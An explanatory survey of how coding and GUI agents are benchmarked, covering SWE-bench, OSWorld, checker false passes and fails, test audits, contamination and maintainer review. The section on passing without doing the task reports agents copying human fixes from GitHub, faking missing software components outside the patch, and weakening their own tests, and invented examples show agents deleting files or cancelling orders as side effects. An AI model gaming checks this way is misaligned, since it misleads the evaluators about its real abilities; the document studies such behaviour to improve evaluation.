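# Evaluating coding and GUI agents beyond success rates

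## How agents are tested and what a success rate records

A coding agent uses an AI model to change software. It reads files, edits them and runs commands in a terminal, step by step, until it has a result to submit. A GUI (graphical user interface) agent, which much of the literature calls a computer-use agent, operates programs and websites by viewing screenshots and sending mouse movements and keystrokes. In both kinds of agent, software around the model, called a scaffold, gives it tools, instructions and memory, so any test of an agent tests the model and scaffold together.

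Researchers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with an automatic check for each. The main figure they report is usually the success rate, the share of tasks whose final result the check accepts. In coding, it is also called the resolve rate or pass rate. SWE-bench (2023), for code, and OSWorld (2024), for desktop tasks, set the pattern for measuring it. Neither is a current measure of the best agents, but their methods of checking results are still widely used.

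### A coding task, from issue to verdict

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built the tasks in *SWE-bench* from the public records of twelve popular Python projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. A user reports a bug or requests a feature in an "issue", and a developer may respond with a "pull request", a proposed set of changes that the project's maintainers can merge into the code. The team collected about 90,000 pull requests and kept those that maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue and that changed the project's test files. They split each one into changes to the program, called the reference patch or gold patch, and changes to the tests, called the test patch. Then they ran the tests with and without the reference patch and discarded every candidate in which no test went from failing to passing. After further checks that the code installed and ran, 2,294 tasks were left.

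Those two test runs also determine which tests are used for grading. The FAIL_TO_PASS list contains the tests that failed without the reference patch and passed with it, which represent the problem in the issue. The PASS_TO_PASS list contains the tests that passed both times, which represent what the program already did correctly. The median task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests.

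The agent receives the text of the issue and the codebase as it stood before the fix, which averages about 438,000 lines. It does not receive the reference patch or the test patch, so it cannot run the new tests used to grade its work. The agent then submits its own patch. A grading program restores the original codebase, installs it, applies the test patch and then the agent's patch, and runs the test files that the test patch touches. The task counts as resolved if every test on both lists passes. It counts as a failure if any test fails or is missing, or if the agent's patch will not apply even after an automatic repair.

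The agent's patch need not resemble the human one, because any patch that makes the tests pass counts as a success. This flexibility is a strength of the design, but it has a related weakness. Brand and Denain (2025) point out in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, that a patch may pass the tests and still introduce bugs they do not cover.

When the benchmark appeared, the best model, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the tasks. It received a selection of files and wrote its patch without running anything, so it was hardly an agent in today's sense. In August 2024, OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that human reviewers had vetted. On September 1, 2026, Claude Opus 5 ranked first with 97.00% on *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), a leaderboard by the benchmarking company Vals AI. Vals AI no longer runs the benchmark on new models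 because scores have saturated.

### A desktop task, from snapshot to verdict

*OSWORLD* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests GUI agents on 369 tasks on a real Ubuntu desktop inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that researchers can reset at will. Each task begins with a configuration file that specifies a snapshot, which is a stored state of the whole machine, and lists setup steps such as downloading files, opening programs and resizing windows. The agent therefore often starts in the middle of somebody's work, for example with a half-finished spreadsheet already on the screen.

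The agent then gets the instruction and a screenshot, in some settings with a text list of the elements on the screen. It responds with an action, such as a click at position (300, 540) or the key combination Ctrl+C. The virtual machine carries out the action and returns a new screenshot. This repeats until the agent outputs DONE, outputs FAIL to declare the task impossible, or runs out of steps (the limit was 15 in the original experiments). FAIL is the right answer for 30 of the tasks, which are infeasible on purpose, for instance because they involve a feature that the program does not have.

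Scoring starts only after the loop has ended. The system first prepares the final state for checking, for example by saving an open file. A "getter" function then extracts the relevant piece of that state, and an "evaluator" function compares it with what the task requires. For an instruction to delete Amazon's cookies, the getter fetches the browser's cookie data and the evaluator looks for any that belong to Amazon. The team wrote 134 different evaluation functions, because a spreadsheet, a mail program and a media player each need their own. *OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) explains that success on a desktop often depends on file contents, metadata or application state that no screenshot shows, so checking the last screenshot would be much simpler but often inadequate.

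Wei and colleagues define a task as a triple (x, e, c), where x is the instruction, e is the procedure that creates the starting environment, and c is a set of success criteria that a program can check. This definition fits both benchmarks. In SWE-bench, x is the issue, e sets up the old codebase, and c is the two lists of tests.

The best model in the original OSWorld experiments completed 12.24% of tasks, compared with about 72% for computer science students who had not used the software before. In July 2025 the OSWorld team repaired some tasks and renamed the benchmark OSWorld-Verified, on which Claude Opus 4.8 later scored 83.5%. XLANG Lab's *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026) reports that score and introduces a much harder successor with 108 workflows. The median workflow takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, and the same Claude model completed 20.6% of them.

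### What the verdict leaves open

SWE-bench and OSWorld both rely on an outcome check, which examines only the final result. A process check examines the steps the agent took to get there. It needs the trajectory, which is the full record of observations, reasoning and actions from one run (a single attempt at a task). The checker is the fixed program that decides pass or fail. Its errors are false passes, where it accepts a wrong result, and false fails, where it rejects a right one.

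In an invented coding task, an online shop has a function that computes order totals, and a customer complains that a 10% discount code also reduces the delivery charge. With the code, an order of $40 of goods plus $5 delivery should total $41.00 but comes to $40.50. The hidden fail-to-pass test uses this order, and the pass-to-pass tests cover orders without a code.

One agent rewrites the calculation so that the discount applies only to the goods, and it correctly passes. Another agent leaves the faulty formula in place and adds 50 cents whenever there is a discount code. The test order now comes to $41.00, so this passes too, but it is a false pass because a customer who pays $12 for express delivery gets a total of $47.30 instead of $48.00. In a third run, the agent makes the proper repair, but while trying out its code it deletes a local settings file that the developer needs and that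 the version-control system does not track. The deletion is a side effect, a change that the task did not ask for. The run still passes because the grader applies the patch to a fresh copy of the codebase, and the deletion is not in the patch.

In a hypothetical task, a customer has two open orders in a web shop, numbers 1041 and 1042, both addressed to Dover, and asks a GUI agent to send order 1042 to 8 Mill Lane, Ashford. When the agent stops, a script checks only the street line of order 1042 in the shop's database. An agent that changes both the street and the town correctly passes. An agent that changes the street but leaves "Dover" in place also passes, although the parcel will go to the wrong town. An agent that opens order 1041 by mistake and cancels it, then enters the new address correctly on order 1042, passes too, although the customer has lost the other order.

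A wider outcome check that compared all the customer's orders before and after the run would catch the cancellation. Finding the missing settings file requires looking at the trajectory or the machine the agent worked on, because the patch would not show that the file is missing.

False fails are just as easy to construct. If the shop's address form automatically shortens "Lane" to "Ln" and the script requires the full word, an agent that does everything right will still fail.

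### How errors change the score

The effect of such errors on a success rate takes one line of algebra. Let s be the true success rate, the share of runs that end in a right result. Let a be the false-pass rate, the share of wrong results that the checker accepts, and b the false-fail rate, the share of right results that it rejects. A share s of all runs is right, and the checker accepts a fraction 1 − b of those. The remaining share, 1 − s, is wrong, and the checker accepts a fraction a of those. The observed success rate P is the sum:

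P = s(1 − b) + (1 − s)a

An agent might be right half the time (s = 0.50) on a benchmark that accepts 20% of wrong results (a = 0.20) and rejects 5% of right ones (b = 0.05). Right results then contribute 0.50 × 0.95 = 0.475 to the score and wrong ones contribute 0.50 × 0.20 = 0.100, so the reported success rate is 57.5%. Because wrongly accepted results can offset wrongly rejected ones, a score can match the true success rate even when many individual verdicts are wrong.

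Both rates are easy to misread as shares of verdicts. In this example a is 20%, but about 17% of *accepted* results are wrong (0.100/0.575). Likewise, b is 5%, but about 6% of *rejected* results are right (0.025/0.425). Audits often report such shares instead. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found that 15.3% of 150 recorded failures were wrong, counting broken tasks as well as false fails. That is a share of FAIL verdicts, so it can't be used as b in the formula.

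Do such errors matter if the aim is only to rank agents? Rearranging the formula gives P = a + s(1 − a − b). If a and b are the same for every agent and add up to less than 1, a higher s always means a higher P. The order survives, though the gaps shrink, here to three quarters of their true size. The trouble starts when the rates differ between agents, and there is no reason why they should not. An agent whose wrong patches are near misses will collect more false passes than one whose wrong patches crash at once, and an agent with unusual but valid solutions will suffer more false fails. Two invented agents show what can happen:

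| | True success rate s | False-pass rate a | False-fail rate b | Observed rate P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.575 |
| Agent B | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.5175 |

Agent B is right more often and ranks almost six points lower.

Published results show a related reversal, caused by a change in the standard of success rather than a measured difference in error rates. *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench* (Ehrenberg, 2026) reports two scores for each model on that coding benchmark. GPT-5.5 beats Claude Fable 5 on the basic solve rate (56.8% to 46.5%), but Claude Fable 5 wins on the "tasteful" solve rate (29.1% to 15.9%), which adds a taste judge's score and task-specific design preferences.

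The formula covers only mistakes about the result, so the runs that deleted a settings file or cancelled an order count in s as true successes. A perfect checker, with a and b both zero, would report P = s and include them. Better checks of the requested result cannot exclude these runs, because those checks do not cover the damage.

### Why success rates are in use all the same

The success rate is still worth measuring, partly because it is cheap and fast to obtain. On the Vals AI leaderboard, one SWE-bench Verified task costs between about one cent and four dollars, depending on the model. Claude Opus 5 cost $1.29 and took under ten minutes per task. At that rate, all 500 tasks cost roughly $645, which would not pay for a panel of experts to read 500 patches. According to Xie, Zhang and colleagues' *OSWorld* project page, running that desktop benchmark on Amazon's cloud service cuts an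 evaluation to within an hour.

This kind of check is also repeatable. Every OSWorld run of a given task can start from the same snapshot. For code, Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page describes a container (a sealed software environment) without network access. Epoch AI removes all project history later than the issue from the container so that a model cannot look up the human fix. The agent may act differently on a second attempt, but it has to meet the same standard, and anyone with the files can run the check again.

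Comparing success rates requires knowing which scaffold was used, since the scaffold affects the score. Brand and Denain cite a rise from 62.3% to 70.2% for Claude 3.7 with a custom scaffold. Vals AI therefore uses one minimal scaffold, with the command line as its only tool, for nearly all its entries. GPT-5.5 resolved 82.6% of the tasks in that scaffold and 76.4% in OpenAI's own Codex.

Scores can also be compared only if they measure the same thing. OSWorld 2.0 has an average of about 27 checkpoints per task, and its leaderboard reports two scores. Epoch AI defines binary accuracy as the share of tasks in which every checkpoint passes, and the partial score as the average fraction of checkpoints that an agent satisfies. *OSWORLD 2.0* justifies the partial score by noting that pass/fail grading gives zero both to an agent that achieved nothing and to one that missed only a last verification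 step. That is a fair point, but the two scores can differ widely. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 20.6% of tasks but had a partial score of 54.8%. Steel.dev, a company that collects such results, lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 77.9% partial and 41.7% strict, from a run with modified tasks and grading. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which Steel.dev's listing identifies as a partial score, so it is not the share of tasks the agent completed.

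## Audits of the tests and checkers behind the scores

For most benchmarks, nobody knows the false-pass rate a or the false-fail rate b. Builders usually check only that a coding task's tests fail on the original code and pass with the reference patch. As Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, this proves that a patch can pass, but not that the tests accept every correct patch or reject every incorrect one.

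Audits look for cases where a test or checker passes incorrect work or fails correct work. An auditor can write extra tests, run an agent's patch and the reference patch on the same inputs and compare the results, or plant faults in the code to see whether any test fails. Engineers can also read the task, the tests and the reference patch side by side. The choice of which runs to audit matters as much as the method, because an audit of patches that passed can find only false passes, and an audit of failed runs finds mostly false fails.

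### Wrong patches that passed

Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *UTBoost*, used a language model to add tests. They gave it the issue, the original tests and an outline of the codebase. The model picked the file, then the function, then the line where a new test belonged, and wrote the test. The team then ran the new test on two versions of the software, one with the reference patch and one with an agent's patch that had passed the official tests. Where the results differed, two of the researchers read the patches and decided whether the official tests had missed something.

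One task is to make the curve-fitting function in seaborn, a plotting library, handle missing values. The official test uses data with missing values in both x and y. One agent's patch dropped the missing values from each column separately and passed the test. But when only x has a missing value, the columns end up with different lengths and the patched function raises an error.

The team found 36 tasks with insufficient tests in two subsets of SWE-bench, Lite (300 tasks) and Verified (500 tasks), and 345 patches wrongly counted as passing. The 345 is the sum of 176 patches on Lite and 169 on Verified, although the two subsets share tasks. It also includes false passes caused by a faulty test-log parser, which sometimes mistook a stray message for a test name. Correcting the parser exposed 64 false passes on Lite and 79 on Verified. The added tests showed that 170 of the 599 passing patches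 on the under-tested Lite tasks (28.4%) were wrong, as were 92 of the 584 on the under-tested Verified tasks (15.7%).

Those percentages cover only the weak tasks, so overall scores changed much less. On Verified, Amazon's first-place coding agent fell from 55.0% to 53.6% and second-place devlo fell from 54.2% to 53.6%, leaving them tied.

SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original pull request changed. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) first tested 877 passing SWE-bench Verified patches, produced by three agents, against all the developers' tests in each project. Of these patches, 68 (7.8%) broke something that the reference patch left working. For example, one patch for the web framework Django encoded session data in a form that the existing decoding function could not read.

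They then built PatchDiff, which uses a language model to write tests meant to pass under one patch and fail under the other. To exclude tests that fail at random, PatchDiff runs each one 20 times under both patches. It keeps a test only if it passes every time under one patch and fails at least once under the other. By this method, 260 of the 877 patches (29.6%) behaved differently from the reference.

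In one task from the mathematics library SymPy, an agent's patch passed the official tests but introduced a bug that the reference patch avoids. With automatic evaluation switched off, SymPy rejected ordinary points because it wrongly treated their coordinates as imaginary. The reference patch corrects the check for imaginary numbers. The agent's patch skipped the check whenever evaluation was off, so SymPy accepted ordinary points but also accepted points whose coordinates really were imaginary.

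Wang and colleagues read 77 of the 260 patches and judged 22 wrong and four right, but could not decide about the other 51. The share of wrong patches in this sample is therefore between 29% and 95%. Counting only the patches they were certain about, they estimate that false passes raise the three agents' resolve rates by about six percentage points.

In mutation testing, the auditor starts with deliberate faults and checks whether the tests catch them. For the online shop in the previous section, the auditor could use the patch that adds 50 cents to every discounted order, which a test order with $12 delivery would catch. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) generated plausible but wrong patches for SWE-bench Verified, and also aimed new tests at code that the old ones never ran. It strengthened the tests for 50.2% of the tasks. The new tests rejected 19.78% of the previously passing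 patches from the top 30 agents. The leading agent's score dropped from 78.80% to 62.20%, which moved it from first place to fifth.

This correction is far larger than the 1.4 points UTBoost took off its top agent's score, although both teams worked on the same 500 tasks. The agents were different and SWE-ABS added tests for many more of the tasks, which may explain much of the gap. Some of the new tests may also be too strict.

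### Why a difference from the reference is not yet an error

If the patches stay the same, adding tests can only lower a score or leave it unchanged. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair*, a review of 33 studies. More tests lower the false-pass rate but can also raise the false-fail rate. Either change lowers the score, so a lower score doesn't prove that the rejected patches were wrong.

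The reference patch is one developer's solution, and it contains decisions that the issue doesn't cover. Suppose a customer of the invented shop buys goods for $9.95 with the 10% code. The discounted price is $8.955, which has to be rounded. The reference patch may round up and an agent's patch down. Comparing the two will show a difference, but the issue is a complaint about delivery charges and gives no basis for deciding which rounding is right.

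According to Wu and colleagues, the SWE-ABS team inspected its new tests for all 500 tasks before the main evaluation and found that, in 53 tasks, some tests depended on peculiarities of the reference patch. The team revised or removed those tests. An older study in the review compared patches for Java bugs with their reference patches. Among 257 patches that earlier researchers had labelled correct, generated tests found 16 that behaved differently from the references. On inspection, ten of these were wrong and six were false alarms. The false alarms were caused partly by inputs that the program was never meant to handle and partly by flaws or optimisations in the references.

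So a difference is a good reason to look at a patch, and somebody then has to compare it with what the issue asked for. People do not always agree about that either. In another study that Wu and colleagues review, 35 professional developers judged 189 patches, with five judgements for each, and all five agreed on only 118. The review recommends keeping "uncertain" as a verdict, as the PatchDiff study did. (Whether a project's maintainers would merge a patch is a different and usually harder test.)

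### Right patches that failed

When OpenAI built SWE-bench Verified, three experts reviewed each of 1,699 candidate tasks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second review of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, those that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers independently reviewed each of the 138 tasks, and another team checked every problem they raised.

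The reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required a particular implementation, a flaw OpenAI calls "narrow" tests. In 18.8%, the tests were too "wide" and checked for functions that the task description did not mention. The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

A task from the code checker Pylint has a narrow test. The issue asks the program to use Python's type hints in its diagrams. The hidden test file imports `get_annotation`, a function that the developer created for the fix and that the issue never mentions. An agent that solves the problem with a function of another name therefore fails before any test runs. A SymPy task has a wide test. The original pull request fixed three bugs and its tests cover all three, but the task describes only one. Models often fixed the described bug and failed on the other two.

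The 59.4% is not an estimate for the whole benchmark, because OpenAI picked tasks that were difficult for a strong model. The flawed tasks number 82, or 16.4% of the 500, and the audit did not cover the other 362. There is good reason to expect fewer flaws in those. Zhang and colleagues audited SWE-Gym, a collection of tasks for training coding agents. In a sample of 512 tasks, 74% of those that a small model never solved had a test that rejects correct patches, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved.

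This audit was stricter than reading alone because it also ran the tests. Two language models judged every assertion (a single checked condition within a test) against the issue. If either model suspected that an assertion was unfair, an agent wrote an alternative fix that followed the issue, and the suspicion counted only if the tests rejected that fix. Of the 2,001 tasks audited, 1,091 (55%) failed. Two authors checked 45 of the suspect assertions without knowing the verdicts. For 33 of them, both agreed that neither the issue nor the code determined the behavior the assertion checked.

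Further support came when the team added the missing requirement to the task descriptions and the small model's passes rose by an average of 2.1 out of eight attempts. One task had looked hard because its description left out something the agent needed to know, and a single extra sentence raised the passes from zero to seven.

### Answers seen in training

An agent can pass an unfair test if its model was trained on the benchmark's tasks or solutions. This is called contamination, and it happens easily when the tasks and solutions come from public projects. OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its staff considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests require an `edit_only` parameter that the issue does not explicitly ask for. The model's recorded reasoning mentions the parameter and places its introduction around Django 4.1 or 4.2.

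OpenAI tested how much task-specific detail three other models could reproduce by having GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5 had the full task and the reference patch, and it could change its approach over 15 turns. One judge model rated how much task-specific detail the answers contained, and another checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much itself. All three models reproduced the reference patch or exact details of the task description for some tasks. Gemini did so for one task when given only the task's ID.

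This is convincing evidence that the models had seen some of the answers. OpenAI does not report how many tasks were affected or how many points the exposure added, both of which are needed to correct a score.

Claude Opus 5 later scored 97.00% on SWE-bench Verified, leaving 15 of the 500 tasks unsolved. Even if all 15 are among the 82 flawed ones, the agent passed at least 67 tasks that OpenAI's reviewers had found extremely difficult or impossible to solve fairly. It may have memorized the answers or made good guesses based on a project's conventions, or the reviewers may have judged some tasks too harshly. The score alone doesn't show which explanation is right. If memory is the reason, the false-fail rate b is lower for models that have seen the answers, so unfair tests give those models an advantage.

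Wu and colleagues rightly treat contamination and weak tests as separate problems. A model can pass even excellent tests with a memorized solution. New tasks help only with memorization, since their tests can still be poor.

### SWE-Bench Pro, recommended and withdrawn

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, whose tasks are longer, span several programming languages and include human-written requirements in their descriptions. The top score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited SWE-Bench Pro too and published the results in July as *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

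An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks based on their instructions, tests and models' attempts. AI agents then investigated each flagged task by running tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final judgement, finding 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In a separate review, five experienced engineers examined each flagged task and judged 249 broken, or 34.1% of the benchmark. OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and withdrew its recommendation. Neither review covered the 445 unflagged tasks, so any broken tasks that the filter missed would add to these counts.

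The two reviews differed most on how often tests check too little. The engineers named this as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review.

The benchmark's own developers went further. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, describe a revision in which they repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89. Their search combined automated audits with 404 hours of work by 23 engineers. The defects they dealt with fall on both sides of the verdict:

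| Main defect | Usual effect | Repaired | Discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests require something the instruction never states | Rejects right answers | 119 | 22 |
| Instruction contradicts the tests | Rejects right answers | 10 | 5 |
| Fault in the grading program or test environment | Rejects right answers | 228 | 19 |
| Instruction gives away part of the solution or tests | Makes the task too easy | 18 | 4 |
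| Tests leave part of the change unchecked | Accepts wrong answers | 1 | 33 |
| Other | Mixed | 15 | 6 |

By this count, 403 of the 480 changed tasks had a defect that can reject right answers, and 56 had one that makes passing too easy. The total is much higher than OpenAI's because it includes many small changes to grading scripts, such as running only the relevant tests instead of a project's whole suite.

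The balance between the two sides is probably misleading. The team examined failed runs one by one but, unlike UTBoost and SWE-ABS, did not run new tests on passing patches. The engineers in OpenAI's audit judged the tests too weak in roughly twice as many tasks as the 34 in the table. One of those 34 tasks adds a cache, a store for quick access to data, to the program Flipt. The tests cover only error handling, so a cache that never stores or returns anything passes.

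If a hidden test checked for behaviour that the instruction left out, Dan and colleagues added that behaviour to the instruction rather than loosen the test. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference patch, then had to solve the task from the revised instruction. The engineers also checked the automated audits' findings and rejected them outright on 45 tasks, most often where the audit had flagged the instruction as leaking the solution.

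The scores changed a great deal after the repair. Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the 642 remaining tasks, and the weakest of the 11 systems tested solves 87.2%. On 51 tasks the team selected as especially hard, scores range more widely, from 52.9% to 98.0%. Many of the failures that used to separate the best agents came from the benchmark, and Dan and colleagues conclude that the small differences left at the top do not reflect capability. The repair does not remove contamination, because the public fixes are older than the models.

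### Scoring a test in both directions

A test suite that rejects every patch will never let a wrong one through. That would be a perfect record if auditors counted only false passes, so a suite also has to earn credit for accepting right patches. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWEPATCHTEST*, turn this into a benchmark for tests. It has 619 tasks and 82,579 patches by coding agents, of which 27,749 pass the official tests and 54,830 fail them. An agent reads the issue and writes a test suite, which the team then runs on the patches. For each task, two shares describe the result:

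w = wrong patches rejected / all wrong patches

c = right patches accepted / all right patches

The wrong-patch detection rate is the average of w over tasks, and the correct-patch acceptance rate is the average of c. The team also records whether the suite fails on the original code and passes with the reference patch, the two-point check that benchmark builders use. The strictest measure, the joint validation rate, is the share of tasks on which a suite passes the two-point check, rejects every wrong patch and accepts every correct one.

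GPT-5.6-sol, the best agent by that measure, passed the two-point check on 59.29% of tasks but reached a joint validation rate of only 9.21%. Its suites rejected 88.57% of wrong patches but accepted just 50.20% of right ones. If such suites graded an agent that was right 80% of the time, and passed every wrong patch they failed to reject, the agent would score 0.80 × 0.502 + 0.20 × 0.114, or about 42%. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote more balanced tests, which rejected 74.12% of wrong patches and accepted 76.47% of right ones.

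The joint rate is strict, because each task has on average about 89 wrong and 45 right patches, and misclassifying even one counts as failure. It also inherits the errors of the official tests, which determine which patches count as right. In one task, for the web server Caddy, the official tests require network addresses in a certain order. The agent's suite ignored the order but required an error message for an empty setting. The issue mentions neither requirement, so the disagreement does not show that the agent's suite was worse.

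Zhang and colleagues also measured errors in both directions in their SWE-Gym audit. Besides the unfair tests, they examined 1,854 different patches that had passed on tasks surviving the audit. For 26.1% of them, two language models classified the patch as wrong and a small program showed that it broke existing behaviour. Another 37.3% remained undecided. Removing tests that reject correct patches evidently still lets many wrong ones pass. A small model wrote these patches, though, and the share might differ for a stronger agent.

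### Checkers for desktop tasks

GUI checkers make the same two kinds of error, and they can also fail when the programs and websites they depend on change. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) reports that the benchmark's makers spent over 400 hours on four rounds of checks before the first release in 2024. Fifteen months later, they had about 300 reported problems to deal with, which took a team of around ten people roughly two months.

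Some tasks no longer worked because websites had changed their layout, blocked automated visitors or removed a feature that the task depended on. Other problems arose because agents found valid solutions that the makers had not expected. One task asked for two paragraphs to be set to double line spacing. Depending on how an agent selected the text, it might also change the empty line between them. Both results are right, but the checker accepted only one. Another task asked for a change to the background of a code editor. The makers had marked it as infeasible, but agents did it with an extension.

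Where possible, XLANG Lab changed the checker rather than the task. It added more accepted answers, allowed small differences in colour, and ignored formatting that did not affect the content, such as a dollar sign in a column of prices. It also changed some checks to look at a web page's address instead of its internal structure. These changes reduce false fails, but each tolerance also risks false passes. For example, a checker that accepts more shades of green may accept one that no user would call green.

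Epoch AI analysed OSWorld in 2025, after this revision. One author inspected all 361 tasks and another reviewed a random sample. They still found serious errors in about 10% of tasks, a rate they describe as normal for AI benchmarks. In one task, the agent must find rental cars in Boston from the 10th to the 11th of the next month, but the checker also requires pickup and return at noon, which the instruction does not mention. In another, the agent must zoom out "a little bit" from 260% in a spreadsheet, but the checker accepts any lower zoom level, even 10%, which makes the cells unreadable.

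About 10% of tasks depended on live websites, so their difficulty could change even if nobody edited the benchmark. The makers had also changed the instructions for another 10% since July. Each correction may improve the benchmark, but agents tested in August and November would have taken slightly different tests, and a higher score in November may come from the corrections rather than from a better agent.

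According to the analysis, around 15% of the tasks need only a terminal, and in another 30% an agent can replace much of the clicking with Python scripts. The checker accepts a spreadsheet that a script filled in. It would be odd to call this a false pass, since the user gets the right result, but it is weak evidence of the agent's skill with a mouse.

### Passing without doing the task

An agent can pass some tasks without doing any work. On the original OSWorld, an agent that declared every task impossible would score about 8%, because some tasks are deliberately infeasible. Coding agents have found more elaborate ways to satisfy a checker, a behaviour known as reward hacking. Researchers have built several benchmarks for it, and Dan and colleagues list ImpossibleBench (2025) among those that measure how often models tailor code to particular tests or rewrite the tests.

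Copying is the best-measured form on SWE-Bench Pro. During their revision, Dan and colleagues found that one frontier model had copied the human solution from the internet on 351 of the tasks it solved. When access to the code-hosting site GitHub was blocked, the model still solved 237 of these tasks but failed the other 114. Copying therefore does not prove that an agent lacked the skill, since this model could evidently have solved about two thirds of the tasks without it. But the score with open access included 114 tasks that the model did not solve by itself.

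The same paper reports a similar result from SWE-Bench Pro Verified, a separate repair of the benchmark. After its developers blocked such leaks, 186 of one model's passes became failures, while only 15 failures became passes. Some models copy less often. With the network open, Claude Opus 5 contacted code-hosting sites in 32 of 642 runs (5.0%) and downloaded the task's own project in 25. Copying therefore inflates some agents' scores more than others' and can distort a ranking.

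A developer who discovered that somebody had already fixed a bug would probably use that fix. But when an agent passes a test this way, the pass doesn't show whether the agent can write the fix itself. Whether looking up a fix counts as cheating therefore depends on whether the benchmark is meant to test finding fixes or writing them, which its designers have to decide in advance.

When agents had no network access and could not download a software component they needed, some fabricated one outside the patch. Dan and colleagues observed this in three tasks with Gemini, and also with Claude Opus 5 and an open-weight model called Inkling. The fakes passed when the grading program ran in the environment the agent had just used, but failed when the team applied the patch to a fresh copy of the project, because the patch did not include them.

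The revised benchmark therefore lets an agent connect only to its own model, removes the project's later history and grades each patch in a clean environment. Such defences can also cause errors. *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (2026) found five tasks on which the reference patch fails under the older version's offline setting, apparently because grading needs a network connection. Version 2 keeps the agent offline but gives the grading program network access.

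A clean environment also doesn't stop a patch from containing an imitation of outside software, so Dan and colleagues search the patches for such imitations and scan the trajectories for downloads and tampering.

The problem is worse when the agent writes part of its own checker. In *TensorBench* (2026), Yan and Kjolstad ask agents to add features to a numerical computing program and write tests for them. A run passes if the program's existing tests and the agent's new ones all succeed. The existing tests are demanding and check that the program's old features still work, but the new feature is tested against little more than the agent's own understanding of it. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest pass rate, at 64.8%. Yan and Kjolstad audit the runs for empty tests, weakened old tests and patches that make no real change to the code, and they caution that even a clean pass does not show that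 the feature is complete.

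## Expert review of code that passed its tests

A maintainer, one of the developers responsible for an open-source project's code, reads each proposed change and either merges it or asks for revisions. Maintainers look for bugs that the tests miss and check whether the code is readable, follows the project's conventions and leaves unrelated parts alone. Benchmark tests rarely measure these last three qualities.

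### Eighteen tasks and no mergeable patch

*Research Update*, published in August 2025 by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared test results with code review on 18 tasks. The tasks were part of an earlier METR trial of how fast developers work with AI, and came from two large projects, the JavaScript library stdlib-js and the Python testing library hypothesis. The projects' maintainers had needed 1.3 hours per task on average.

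Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in a basic scaffold, passed the human-written tests in 38% of its runs (±19 percentage points). METR then picked one run per task at random. Its staff reviewed 15 of the resulting patches and found that none could be merged without changes.

Only four of the 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own. Three had poor documentation, three had formatting or typing faults, two had other quality problems and one still got the core function wrong. One of the 18 tasks was to write a function that cuts text only between visible characters, so that a family emoji made of several codes stays in one piece. The agent's function worked as well as the developer's, but the agent did not use an existing helper function, added unnecessary input checks and did not provide adequate tests or documentation.

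METR estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to make a patch mergeable, or 26 minutes if it had passed the tests. That is about a third of the time the original work took. These are rough guesses by people who had not written the original code.

Four patches is also a very small sample. If half of all passing patches were mergeable, a sample of four would contain none about 6% of the time (0.5⁴). The reviewers did not maintain the projects, and they knew an agent had written every patch.

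### A blind review by maintainers

METR addressed most of these weaknesses in a larger study in March 2026. It recruited four active maintainers, two from the machine-learning library scikit-learn and one each from the documentation generator Sphinx and the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 patches for 95 SWE-bench Verified tasks, and 265 of the patches had passed the benchmark's tests. The patches came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

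The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, in private copies of their projects restored to their state at the time of each issue. They did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They accepted the patch or requested changes, gave a main reason for any rejection, and rated how close it was to being mergeable. As concessions to the agents, METR removed leftover debugging files and asked the reviewers to overlook missing tests. Reviewers saw the same issue several times, with patches by different models, but METR found no sign that this made them stricter or more lenient.

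The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that their projects had already merged, and accepted 68% of them. On average, they rated these patches 90% of the way to mergeable, which suggests that many of the rejections were about final details.

METR uses the 68% as a baseline and divides each model's acceptance rate by it:

adjusted score = share accepted / 0.68

So a model with 34% of its patches accepted gets an adjusted score of 50%. The test results need no adjustment, because all the human patches pass the tests.

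The adjustment solves the earlier formula for an imperfect checker, P = s(1 − b) + (1 − s)a, for s with b = 0.32 and a = 0. It therefore assumes that reviewers reject good patches at the same rate whoever wrote them and never accept bad ones. If they accepted 10% of bad patches, an acceptance rate of 34% would mean that only 41% of patches were good, since (0.34 − 0.10)/(0.68 − 0.10) ≈ 0.41.

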